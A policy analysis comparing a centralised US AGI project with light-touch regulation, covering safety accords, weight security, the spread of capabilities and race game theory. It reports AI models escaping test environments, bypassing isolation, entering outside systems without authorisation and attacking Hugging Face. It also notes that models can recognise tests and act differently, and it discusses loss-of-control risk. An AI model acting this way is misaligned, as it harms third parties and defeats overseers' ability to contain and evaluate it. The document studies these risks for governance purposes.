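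The reporting and audit features address the risk that missing safeguards go unnoticed. Staff could dissent anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve their complaints rather than just file them. A special inspector general could examine the project's methods. These measures would help people inside the government spot missing safeguards, though the public would still learn little. However, existing whistleblower law covers contractors only for a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for AI, so Hastings-Woodhouse asks Congress to broaden it.

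Unlike a company, a single project can use one set of pause thresholds without fear that a less careful domestic competitor will benefit. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A government project wouldn't need that exception for American rivals, but it might well want one for China.

### What companies have promised

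Under light-touch regulation, the nearest thing to a common safety standard is the White House Accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
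2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

Three of these layers concern noticing failures, the area where a company that cuts corners most needs watching. The accord gives no one new authority, since managers could already order all of these measures. It creates no regulatory requirements or penalties, so it can affect a company's willingness to adopt the measures only through reputation. The auditors report to the company's board, and outsiders may not learn what they find.

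The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committees, which they "will aim to" convene by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet all these deadlines without an auditor having examined any of its models.

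Leading developers agreed in early August to a voluntary framework that lets officials review frontier models. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the public would not see the framework for now. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review a company passed was demanding or a formality. This weakens one of the main advantages of light-touch regulation over a secret government project.

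### What happened in 2026

Several of the practices in the accord were in place before anyone signed it, but they had not always worked. In the most serious known case, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and data, along with other organisations. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the model behind the breach had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

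Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other people's systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino, and Meta disclosed a testing incident too. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret because it may include many trivial events, and because a company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

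The events before the Hugging Face attack give more evidence about whether OpenAI was willing to put safeguards in place. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

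A Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that OpenAI's systems tried to break into organisations without being told to in more than ten incidents, and that the targets included US government websites. According to the summary, a company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and has slowed some of its AI development, but needs to improve faster.

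In this case, two people noticed the problem and the executives had the authority to act, but the executives weren't willing to accept a delay. They cited a release date, which is the kind of pressure that *Racing to the Precipice* describes. But competition may not be the whole explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, when the commercial race was much less intense. An organisation can also neglect security because it is growing fast or finds precautions tedious, and a government project assembled in a hurry could do the same.

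OpenAI became more willing to stop after the attacks. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that by late September it had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. So a company in the middle of a race can stop, contrary to what the simple race model would predict. But it took a public failure to make OpenAI stop, so its example is reassuring only if early failures are small enough to survive.

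The attack and the warnings could become public because Hugging Face was an outside victim with no reason to keep quiet, and employees could show their emails to journalists. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) then called for the company to replace its management and predicted high punitive damages if victims sued, with the ignored warnings as evidence. The accord has no penalties, but courts can still impose some. In a classified project, officials might have kept both the attack and the warnings secret, and suing the government is often harder than suing a company. Being worse at noticing failures may therefore also make a project less willing to prevent them.

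### Whether competition can raise standards

Defenders of light-touch regulation can reply that the race model leaves out customers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants one that follows instructions, and it can switch suppliers. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned," as quoted by Basu. Competing developers can also try different safety methods and copy whatever works. A single project would have no domestic competitors to learn from, and no pressure from them to improve.

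The race model can include this reply with one small change, which is to assume that customers' trust restores part of the speed teams lose by taking precautions. At full enmity, with µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the six-team race becomes as safe as the original two-team race once trust restores two thirds of the lost speed. This assumes that all six teams, including the foreign one, benefit equally from trust, and that the teams in the two-team race don't benefit at all. If trust restored only half of the lost speed, the risk would be 67% in the six-team race, against 50% in the two-team race. Competition for customers could therefore offset the added risk of the light-touch option in principle, but the effect would have to be strong.

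Customers seem to ask for assurance. In 2025 a start-up called AIUC released a framework for auditing AI safety. According to Deutscher, several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 companies contributed to it. Buyers that large can require an audit in their contracts without waiting for a law.

The 2026 incidents suggest this pressure is not yet strong enough. Google also disclosed, as 杨 notes, that its systems had left their test environments and attacked other computers, so at least four competing companies had such failures. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast for four years and cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its infrastructure.

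Even when a customer insists on an audit, the results may be less informative than they seem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites evidence that models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

Customers also can't reward precautions they never see. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, before the company had released the models. A developer that uses its best systems internally for AI research could skip safeguards for months without losing sales, and most victims of a catastrophe would never have been its customers. Competition is therefore likely to improve the reliability of products more than the safety of unreleased models, where loss of control might begin.

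### Limits agreed between companies

If competition doesn't raise standards enough by itself, companies could agree on limits that none of them would pass without adequate safeguards. In the race model, they would be leaving the equilibrium together. Each company might prefer a race in which everyone is careful but risk falling behind if it is careful alone. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out when the situation is especially dangerous.

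The accord is a small step in this direction. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, according to Mascellino. They could negotiate a limit at these meetings, but agreeing to meet doesn't commit any of them to stop at one.

An agreed limit also needs a common measure, and in 2025 the companies' own safety rules differed widely. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* compares how much a developer could increase its effective compute before it had to test for dangerous abilities again. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. OpenAI's rules required new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

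The rules were even less clear about which test results should stop development. Only xAI, Elon Musk's company, named the tests it would use, and it hadn't decided what scores would trigger a response. Companies that haven't settled this for themselves will find it hard to agree on a common rule for stopping.

Even with a shared measure, the companies would need a way to check each other's figures and a penalty for leaving the agreement. Every leading developer would also have to join, since one that stayed out could overtake those that kept to the limit. Congress could pass a law that requires them all to take part and sets the penalties, without creating a national project.

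A national project would solve part of the problem, because its director could inspect every large American training run instead of relying on competitors' figures. It would still need to decide which results should trigger a pause, which Hastings-Woodhouse expects to take significant research. The director would also struggle to tell whether a foreign rival was keeping to the same limit until the verification project Hastings-Woodhouse proposes produced something usable.

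## Estimating how far dangerous capabilities would spread

A pause or an agreed limit binds only the developers that accept it. If a criminal group has a copy of the model, or another country has built an equally capable one, the original developer's caution no longer protects anyone from its capabilities. The comparison therefore needs an estimate of who else would get a dangerous capability, by what route, and how soon.

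A British test from December 2026 gives an example of what could spread. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how OpenAI's newest models did on the hardest cyber range the institute has built, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security design review, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours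 and 18 minutes with about $50 of computing.

Thesis9 points out that the test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do, but testing without safeguards is the right way to assess proliferation, because someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security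 Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Five routes out of a developer's hands

A capability can spread by five routes. The table applies them to the two reference cases.

| Route | How the capability spreads | National project | Light-touch regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Someone copies a trained model | One target, under government guard | Five targets, each as secure as its managers choose |
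| Leaked research methods | Someone learns how to train a similar model | Narrower, because of vetting and secrecy | Wide, because staff change jobs and talk to each other |
| Open release | A developer publishes its weights | Closed for the project's models, open for foreign and smaller American ones | Open |
| Imitation | A rival trains its own model on a better model's answers | Closed for models the project keeps to itself, open for versions it licenses | Open to anyone who can get an account |
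| Independent development | Someone else reaches the same result | Closed to large American training runs, open abroad | Open |

The project makes it harder for dangerous capabilities to spread by any route inside the United States, but US law has little force over developers in China. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Unless Congress keeps lowering the legal limit on training compute, US developers who stay under it will eventually be able to train models that only the project could train before.

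Imitation requires the least access, since the rival only has to become a customer. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs and reproduce their capabilities. The reference project could deny rivals these outputs by keeping its best models away from customers. This would slow Chinese developers considerably if much of their apparent progress rests on such copying, as the committees maintain, but would make little difference if they would have made that progress anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a model's ability comes from another model's answers, so estimates of the project's benefit should allow for both possibilities.

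### What it takes to protect the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, showed how much money a thief could save by stealing a model. OpenAI had reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked.

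RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attackers each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Industry best practice throughout the organisation |
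| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees | Few people with access to the weights, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | Critical protections built into hardware, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, and eight independent layers |

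The levels are cumulative, so an SL5 system must also meet the requirements of the other four levels. In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It also said that products already on the market could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

This supports part of Aschenbrenner's case for a national project, because companies probably can't stop the best-resourced states by themselves. But RAND called for the government's help, which is less than government control. Intelligence agencies could warn private companies about attackers, vet their staff and test their defences. Government control doesn't guarantee security either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among its examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered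 severe breaches.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, China can steal the weights under either option, and the choice affects only whether weaker attackers can steal them too.

A project does have an advantage at SL5 because it doesn't need customers. A company has to connect its best model to the internet to sell it, and RAND said developers needed more research before they could run a public service at that level of security. The reference project can keep its strongest model on an isolated network and license only weaker versions. This would make its own researchers less productive, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how much less and whether the added security was worth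 it.

Little is publicly known about how secure the leading companies are in 2026. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This is one person's guess, and the speaker said nobody had stated the levels publicly. If it is roughly right, the companies can keep out many criminals but not a leading intelligence service. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams trying to improve protection without slowing development. OpenAI's managers faced the same conflict when they put a release date ahead of their employees' warnings.

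Even a willing government couldn't provide the highest level of security immediately. The first revision of a technical standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026, and RAND expected some of the necessary work to take years. A project that started in January 2027 would therefore have to train its first models at a lower level or wait.

Research methods are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the building and notice when someone tries to copy them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away a method. They propose five security levels for methods too, based mainly on compartmentalisation, which means each researcher learns only what the job requires. The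 top two levels could involve isolated sites, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

A government project could impose such rules more easily than a company that competes for staff. But it would start with researchers who had worked in ordinary offices for years, and those who refused to join would take what they knew elsewhere. Vetting can also fail, as it did with the atomic spies of the 1940s. Dividing the work into compartments also makes researchers less likely to notice a danger that depends on several parts of the system, because each researcher sees only one part.

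### Whether one target is safer than five

Centralising AI development could improve security, because one site is easier to guard than five, but it could also give attackers more ways in. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares the attack surface in each case, meaning all the points at which an attacker could get in. A merger would reduce the part that grows with the number of projects, since each has its own security systems and models to protect. It wouldn't reduce the part that grows with the number of people and buildings. If the single project became much larger than the companies it replaced, its attack surface could be larger than all of theirs combined.

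Forethought accepts that a single project would have more money for security and better access to government expertise. But foreign intelligence services would also have more reason to attack the only place where the United States was building AGI, and they would probably start earlier, leaving less time to put defences in place. Forethought considers it unclear whether the stronger defences or the stronger attacks would matter more.

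If each of five companies has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance that all five keep them is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 41%. This calculation assumes that thefts from different companies are independent, and the yearly risks in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk for each developer | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in three years |
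|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies with their own security | 10% | 41% | 79% |
| Five companies with government-supplied security | 3% | 14% | 37% |
| One national project | 20% | 20% | 49% |

With these numbers, the project is twice as likely to lose its weights as any one company, but still safer than the five companies together. It would be less safe than the five if the government helped protect them. The project and the five companies together are equally risky when each company's yearly risk is about 4.4%.

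The assumption of independence is probably false. The companies use similar software and buy from the same suppliers, so a single flaw could expose all of them, and they have some of the same enemies. Suppose half of each company's 10% risk comes from a weakness all five share. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 41% to about 28%. If thieves always rob all five or none, it falls to 10%, half the project's risk. Dependence can also raise the chance of a theft. A thief who needs only one good model may stop after the first success, and if two companies never lost their weights in the same year, the chance of at least one theft would be 50%.

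So whether the project beats five companies with their own security depends heavily on how the thefts are related. If the government supplies the companies' security and each has a 3% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft can't exceed 15%, however the thefts are related, which is still below the project's 20%. But correlated thefts do more damage, because losing five models at once is worse than losing one, and the chance of at least one theft doesn't measure that difference.

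The 20% risk assumed for the project is open to challenge. If the government can reduce a company's risk to 3%, the same guards and experts should be able to do that at the project, unless its size and importance raise its risk almost sevenfold. If attackers aimed at the project all the effort they would otherwise have divided among five companies, its risk would be about 14%, the same as for the five companies together. Its risk would be higher than that only if it attracted additional attacks or had a larger attack surface than the five companies combined. Its risk could be lower if guarding one site well costs less than guarding five. A supporter of the project could reasonably assume 8%, which would make the project safer than either arrangement with five companies.

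The risk also depends on who the thieves are. China has a strong reason to attack a single American project, but an ordinary criminal gang doesn't become more capable because the target is more valuable. For illustration, suppose that each company has a 5% yearly risk of theft by leading states and another 5% by everyone else, while the project's risks are 18% and 2%. The chance that a leading state steals at least one model in a given year is then 23% with five companies and 18% with the project. For the other thieves, it falls from 23% to 2%. Forethought, without using numbers, also concludes that centralisation is more likely to reduce the spread to many actors than to stop China. People who mainly fear terrorists therefore have more reason to support a project on these grounds than people who mainly want to protect the American lead.

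Whether government-supplied security for private companies is realistic depends on the legal arrangement. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and describe four approaches for AI:

- **Government-enforced standards:** Congress passes a law, and a regulator inspects high-risk developers, tries to break into their systems and can suspend their operations.
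- **Authorisation for federal use:** only companies that meet the standard may sell to the government.
- **Industry certification:** the companies write the standard themselves, and outside assessors audit those that join.
- **Self-regulation:** companies choose their own security and cooperate with the government where they wish.

Mitch and colleagues expect only the first approach to give strong protection against other states, and it would also burden the companies most. They expect self-regulation, which is close to the current American arrangement, to give the least protection. A 3% risk would therefore probably require a new law. The national project would require one too, but a law aimed only at the 3% risk would not have to merge the companies or decide what they may train.

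### How long a secret lasts

Security measures can't contain a model once its developer releases the weights, because anyone can download and adapt them and the developer can't recall the copies. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known frontier Chinese models are open-weight. The lag between these models and the best closed ones therefore shows how long a capability stays with a few developers if nobody steals it.

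The November 2026 House report gives the clearest recent figure, though only for cyberattacks. In September, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a few thousand dollars of computing would be enough to remove the model's safeguards.

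The five-month figure comes from a single comparison in one field, made by a competitor of Zhipu. The committees conclude that the United States can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity, but five months is not much less than six. The gap could be longer for other dangerous skills, such as biological design. Still, if open-weight developers again needed five months to catch up, a downloadable model with the abilities that defeated Zero Energy would exist by about May 2027. At that point, a national project that began in January and took a year to merge its research teams would still be moving people to its new sites.

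Criminals don't need the best model either. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public accounts cited in the House report, the attacker used an open-source Chinese testing tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

American companies already depend on such models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. Between them, the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), which also covers the investigation, reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash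 has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

Using a Chinese model to answer questions about a holiday flat isn't dangerous in itself, and running it on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China. But these cases show how hard it would be to trace or withdraw a dangerous model after its release. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending is a poor measure of how widely companies use the models. Users can also rename a model and build it into other products. The committees compare the problem to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress is paying $5 billion to remove and replace, but that equipment is easier to find than a model.

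A national project would do nothing about these models unless it came with a ban on using them or an agreement with China. It might even increase demand for them if American businesses could no longer buy the best American models. The committees' chairmen want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. This would reduce dependence on China, but it would also increase the spread of capabilities through open release, which a national project is meant to stop. Beijing may limit that spread itself, since it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

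Secrecy contains a capability only until someone else gets it by the fastest route still open. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves would get it after three months, imitators after eight and independent developers after twelve. Perfect protection of the weights would delay its spread by five months, and stopping the imitators as well would add another four. Independent developers would still have the capability after a year, however well the original site was guarded. If one of them published its weights, everyone else would have it too.

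The delay also has to be weighed against the project's speed, because a capability that spreads more slowly once developed can still spread earlier if it is developed sooner. If the project developed a capability a year earlier than the companies would have, and thieves stole it nine months later, they would have it three months before the companies would have developed it.

Barnett and Scher rate misuse risk as low for a national project that tries to control AI development worldwide. If such a project succeeded, it could also stop Chinese open releases. The reference project does not have that aim, so it would not restrict foreign models. Its misuse risk should still be rated lower than the light-touch regime's, because it would stop American open releases and make theft harder for ordinary criminals. But the risk would be low only if foreign developers also held back.

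### Using the delay for defence

If dangerous capabilities spread anyway, the time before they do is useful mainly for preparing. One way to prepare is defensive acceleration, which means investing heavily in technologies that protect people from attack. Society then relies less on keeping dangerous tools from everyone and more on making them less harmful. Barnett and Scher trace the idea to a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Supporters of light-touch regulation can argue that their approach suits this strategy, because many companies with access to strong models can look for weaknesses in their own systems and sell protection to others. A secret project might find the same weaknesses, but a hospital or a small bank could not use its model to repair them.

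The argument is strongest for software. The owner of a program can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user at almost no cost, so a few months' warning can protect millions of computers. But after a flaw is found, someone still has to write, test and install the fix. Old equipment in factories and hospitals may go without fixes for years, and an attacker needs only one vulnerable system.

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because they think some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to make than to defend against. They also expect openly released models to help people develop such weapons. A vaccine can't be distributed as quickly as a software patch. It has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to billions of people, while a contagious disease spreads by itself. If this is right, a five-month head start that is useful against hackers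 may be nearly worthless against a new pathogen.

Defenders of light-touch regulation can argue that some protections work against many pathogens at once. Masks and air filters don't depend on knowing which virus is in the air, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill as well as a model's advice. These are good reasons to invest in defence under either option, but attackers still have an advantage because defences must be in place before the attack, and installing air filters across a country takes much longer than downloading a model. The light-touch case is therefore much weaker for biology than for cybersecurity. A government that accepted the case for cybersecurity could still require companies to keep the most dangerous biological capabilities out of open-weight models, though it could not impose this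 on foreign developers.

Private companies sometimes withhold dangerous results, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview from general release. A more unusual case arose in December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

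In this case, private companies told officials about a danger and kept the details from the public. The director of a national project could have ordered the same secrecy, and could also have ordered a pause, which the companies did not announce. Under light-touch regulation, secrecy depends on every company that makes the discovery, and one that wanted the credit could publish it. Neither arrangement can stop foreign researchers from finding the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, saying that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

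## Estimating how rival states would respond

American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so the effects of a national project depend partly on how Beijing responds. Political scientists call the underlying problem a security dilemma. One country takes steps to make itself safer, its rivals feel less safe and respond, and all of them can end up in more danger even though nobody planned an attack. The dilemma is worst when rivals can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The two are unusually hard to tell apart in AI, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can also find them in another country's.

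Supporters of a national project argue that a larger American lead would leave time for caution. Opponents argue that an open bid for dominance would lead China to speed up its own work, steal American technology or sabotage the project. Both could be right, because a project could speed up American AI development and still shorten the American lead if China sped up enough.

### How large a reaction cancels the gain

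Suppose the United States needs 24 months to reach AGI and China needs 30, so the lead is six months. A national project pools the companies' chips and researchers, which makes American development 25% faster, but bureaucracy then slows it by 10%. Development now runs at 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125 times its original speed, so the United States needs 24 ÷ 1.125 ≈ 21.3 months.

| Case | United States needs | China needs | American lead |
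|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Project, China doesn't react | 21.3 months | 30 months | 8.7 months |
| Project, China speeds up by 10% | 21.3 months | 27.3 months | 5.9 months |
| Project, China speeds up by 20% | 21.3 months | 25 months | 3.7 months |
| Project, China speeds up by 40% | 21.3 months | 21.4 months | 0.1 months |

A Chinese speed-up of about 10% cancels the gain, and one of about 40% removes almost the whole lead.

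These figures assume the reference project works at full strength from its first day, but it might need a year to merge the companies' teams. If American speed fell by 10% during that year and pooling helped only afterwards, the United States would need 23.7 months, and its lead would grow by about a week if China didn't react. If China sped up by 20% as soon as Congress passed the law, the lead would shrink to 1.3 months. China might also need a year to speed up, and the lead would then be 3.3 months.

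A longer lead doesn't always mean more time for safety research. Suppose the US stops just short of AGI and waits until China has almost caught up. If China doesn't react to a national project, the wait ends in month 30, as it would without one. The project only lets researchers spend more of those 30 months studying nearly finished systems. If China speeds up by 20% in response, the wait ends in month 25, and the US can't recover those five months by moving faster.

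### What the two countries' compute suggests

The assumed 25% may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that pooling would give the project four to five times the compute of the largest single American effort, or about a year of growth. If that brought AGI a full year sooner, the United States would need 12 months to reach it, or 13.3 after the loss to bureaucracy. China would then have to speed up by 55% to keep the American lead at six months.

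More compute doesn't shorten development in proportion, because large training runs need smaller experiments and test runs first, and these take time however many chips a developer owns. Pooling the companies' compute is also a one-time gain.

Epoch AI calculated in July 2025 that a project that pooled computing power and spent heavily could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest at the time of the estimate. The run would need the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. One version of the calculation assumes three years of spending at $244 billion a year, so a project that began in January 2027 would probably reach that scale after 2027. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, could both prompt such a project and cut off its chip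 supply.

China has much less computing capacity to start from. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, but it suggests that China would struggle to match the computing capacity of a pooled American project.

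To shorten the lead, China only has to move faster than it otherwise would have, and Beijing can pool its own companies' chips too. Compute can't be the only thing that determines how fast China advances. If the computing power behind the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the gap between these two sites amounts to about two years of growth, yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind. Better methods and copying must explain much of the difference, and a more frightened government could put more effort into both.

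### The Manhattan Trap, premise by premise

The best-known argument that a project would defeat its own purpose comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument what supporters of a race believe, and then try to show that the same beliefs make racing too dangerous. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
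2. States understand this and care most about their own survival.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack it or steal from it.
4. Only very fast progress could produce such an advantage, and fast progress makes the system harder to control. Losing control of something stronger than every army would also be disastrous.
5. A system that the project did control would give a few people enormous power at home.
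6. Both states would therefore rather hold back together than race, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

The first premise requires AI to improve armies suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or step in before it was too late. It also requires AI to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities isn't at anyone's mercy. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, the United States has less reason to start a national project, and China has less reason to attack it.

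Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid the third step, and think none of them works. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to. The project might stay secret, but it would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity, which other countries can observe. Or China might expect to win and leave the project alone, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for caution. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because stopping China from keeping up by stealing the results would give it more reason to attack.

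The sixth step depends on a distinction from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint halt. In a trust dilemma, racing is the better choice only against a rival that races. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to reverse the last two numbers, which would contradict their text.)

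With these payoffs, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p on average from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better if p exceeds one ninth, about 11%, so verification could be far from perfect and still provide enough assurance. But if holding back together were worth only 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

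Even a state that fears extinction may race if it has no trust in its rival. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. A US government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will build it.

The trap argument applies only to people who accept its first premise. Many politicians want to stay ahead of China for less dramatic reasons, such as better weapons and a stronger economy. Katzke and Futerman don't object to that, and say a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The reference project might be hard to classify, because it aims to reach AGI first but has no stated aim of dominating anyone, and Beijing would have to judge whether it has an unstated one.

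### Whether restraint could hold

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes one payoff at a time until the game becomes a trust dilemma. The numbers below are the paper's illustrations, and its argument depends only on the order of the payoffs.

| What they take into account | Both hold back | One races alone | One holds back alone | Both race | Best reply to a rival that holds back |
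|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| Catastrophic risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race |
| Doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Either |
| Deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back |

A slight lead in AI may not be enough for a state to dominate its rivals, which lowers the expected benefit of racing alone. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals can stay close through theft, imitation and sabotage. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, the leader might pull away, but it would also be more likely to lose control of them, in which case no state would dominate.

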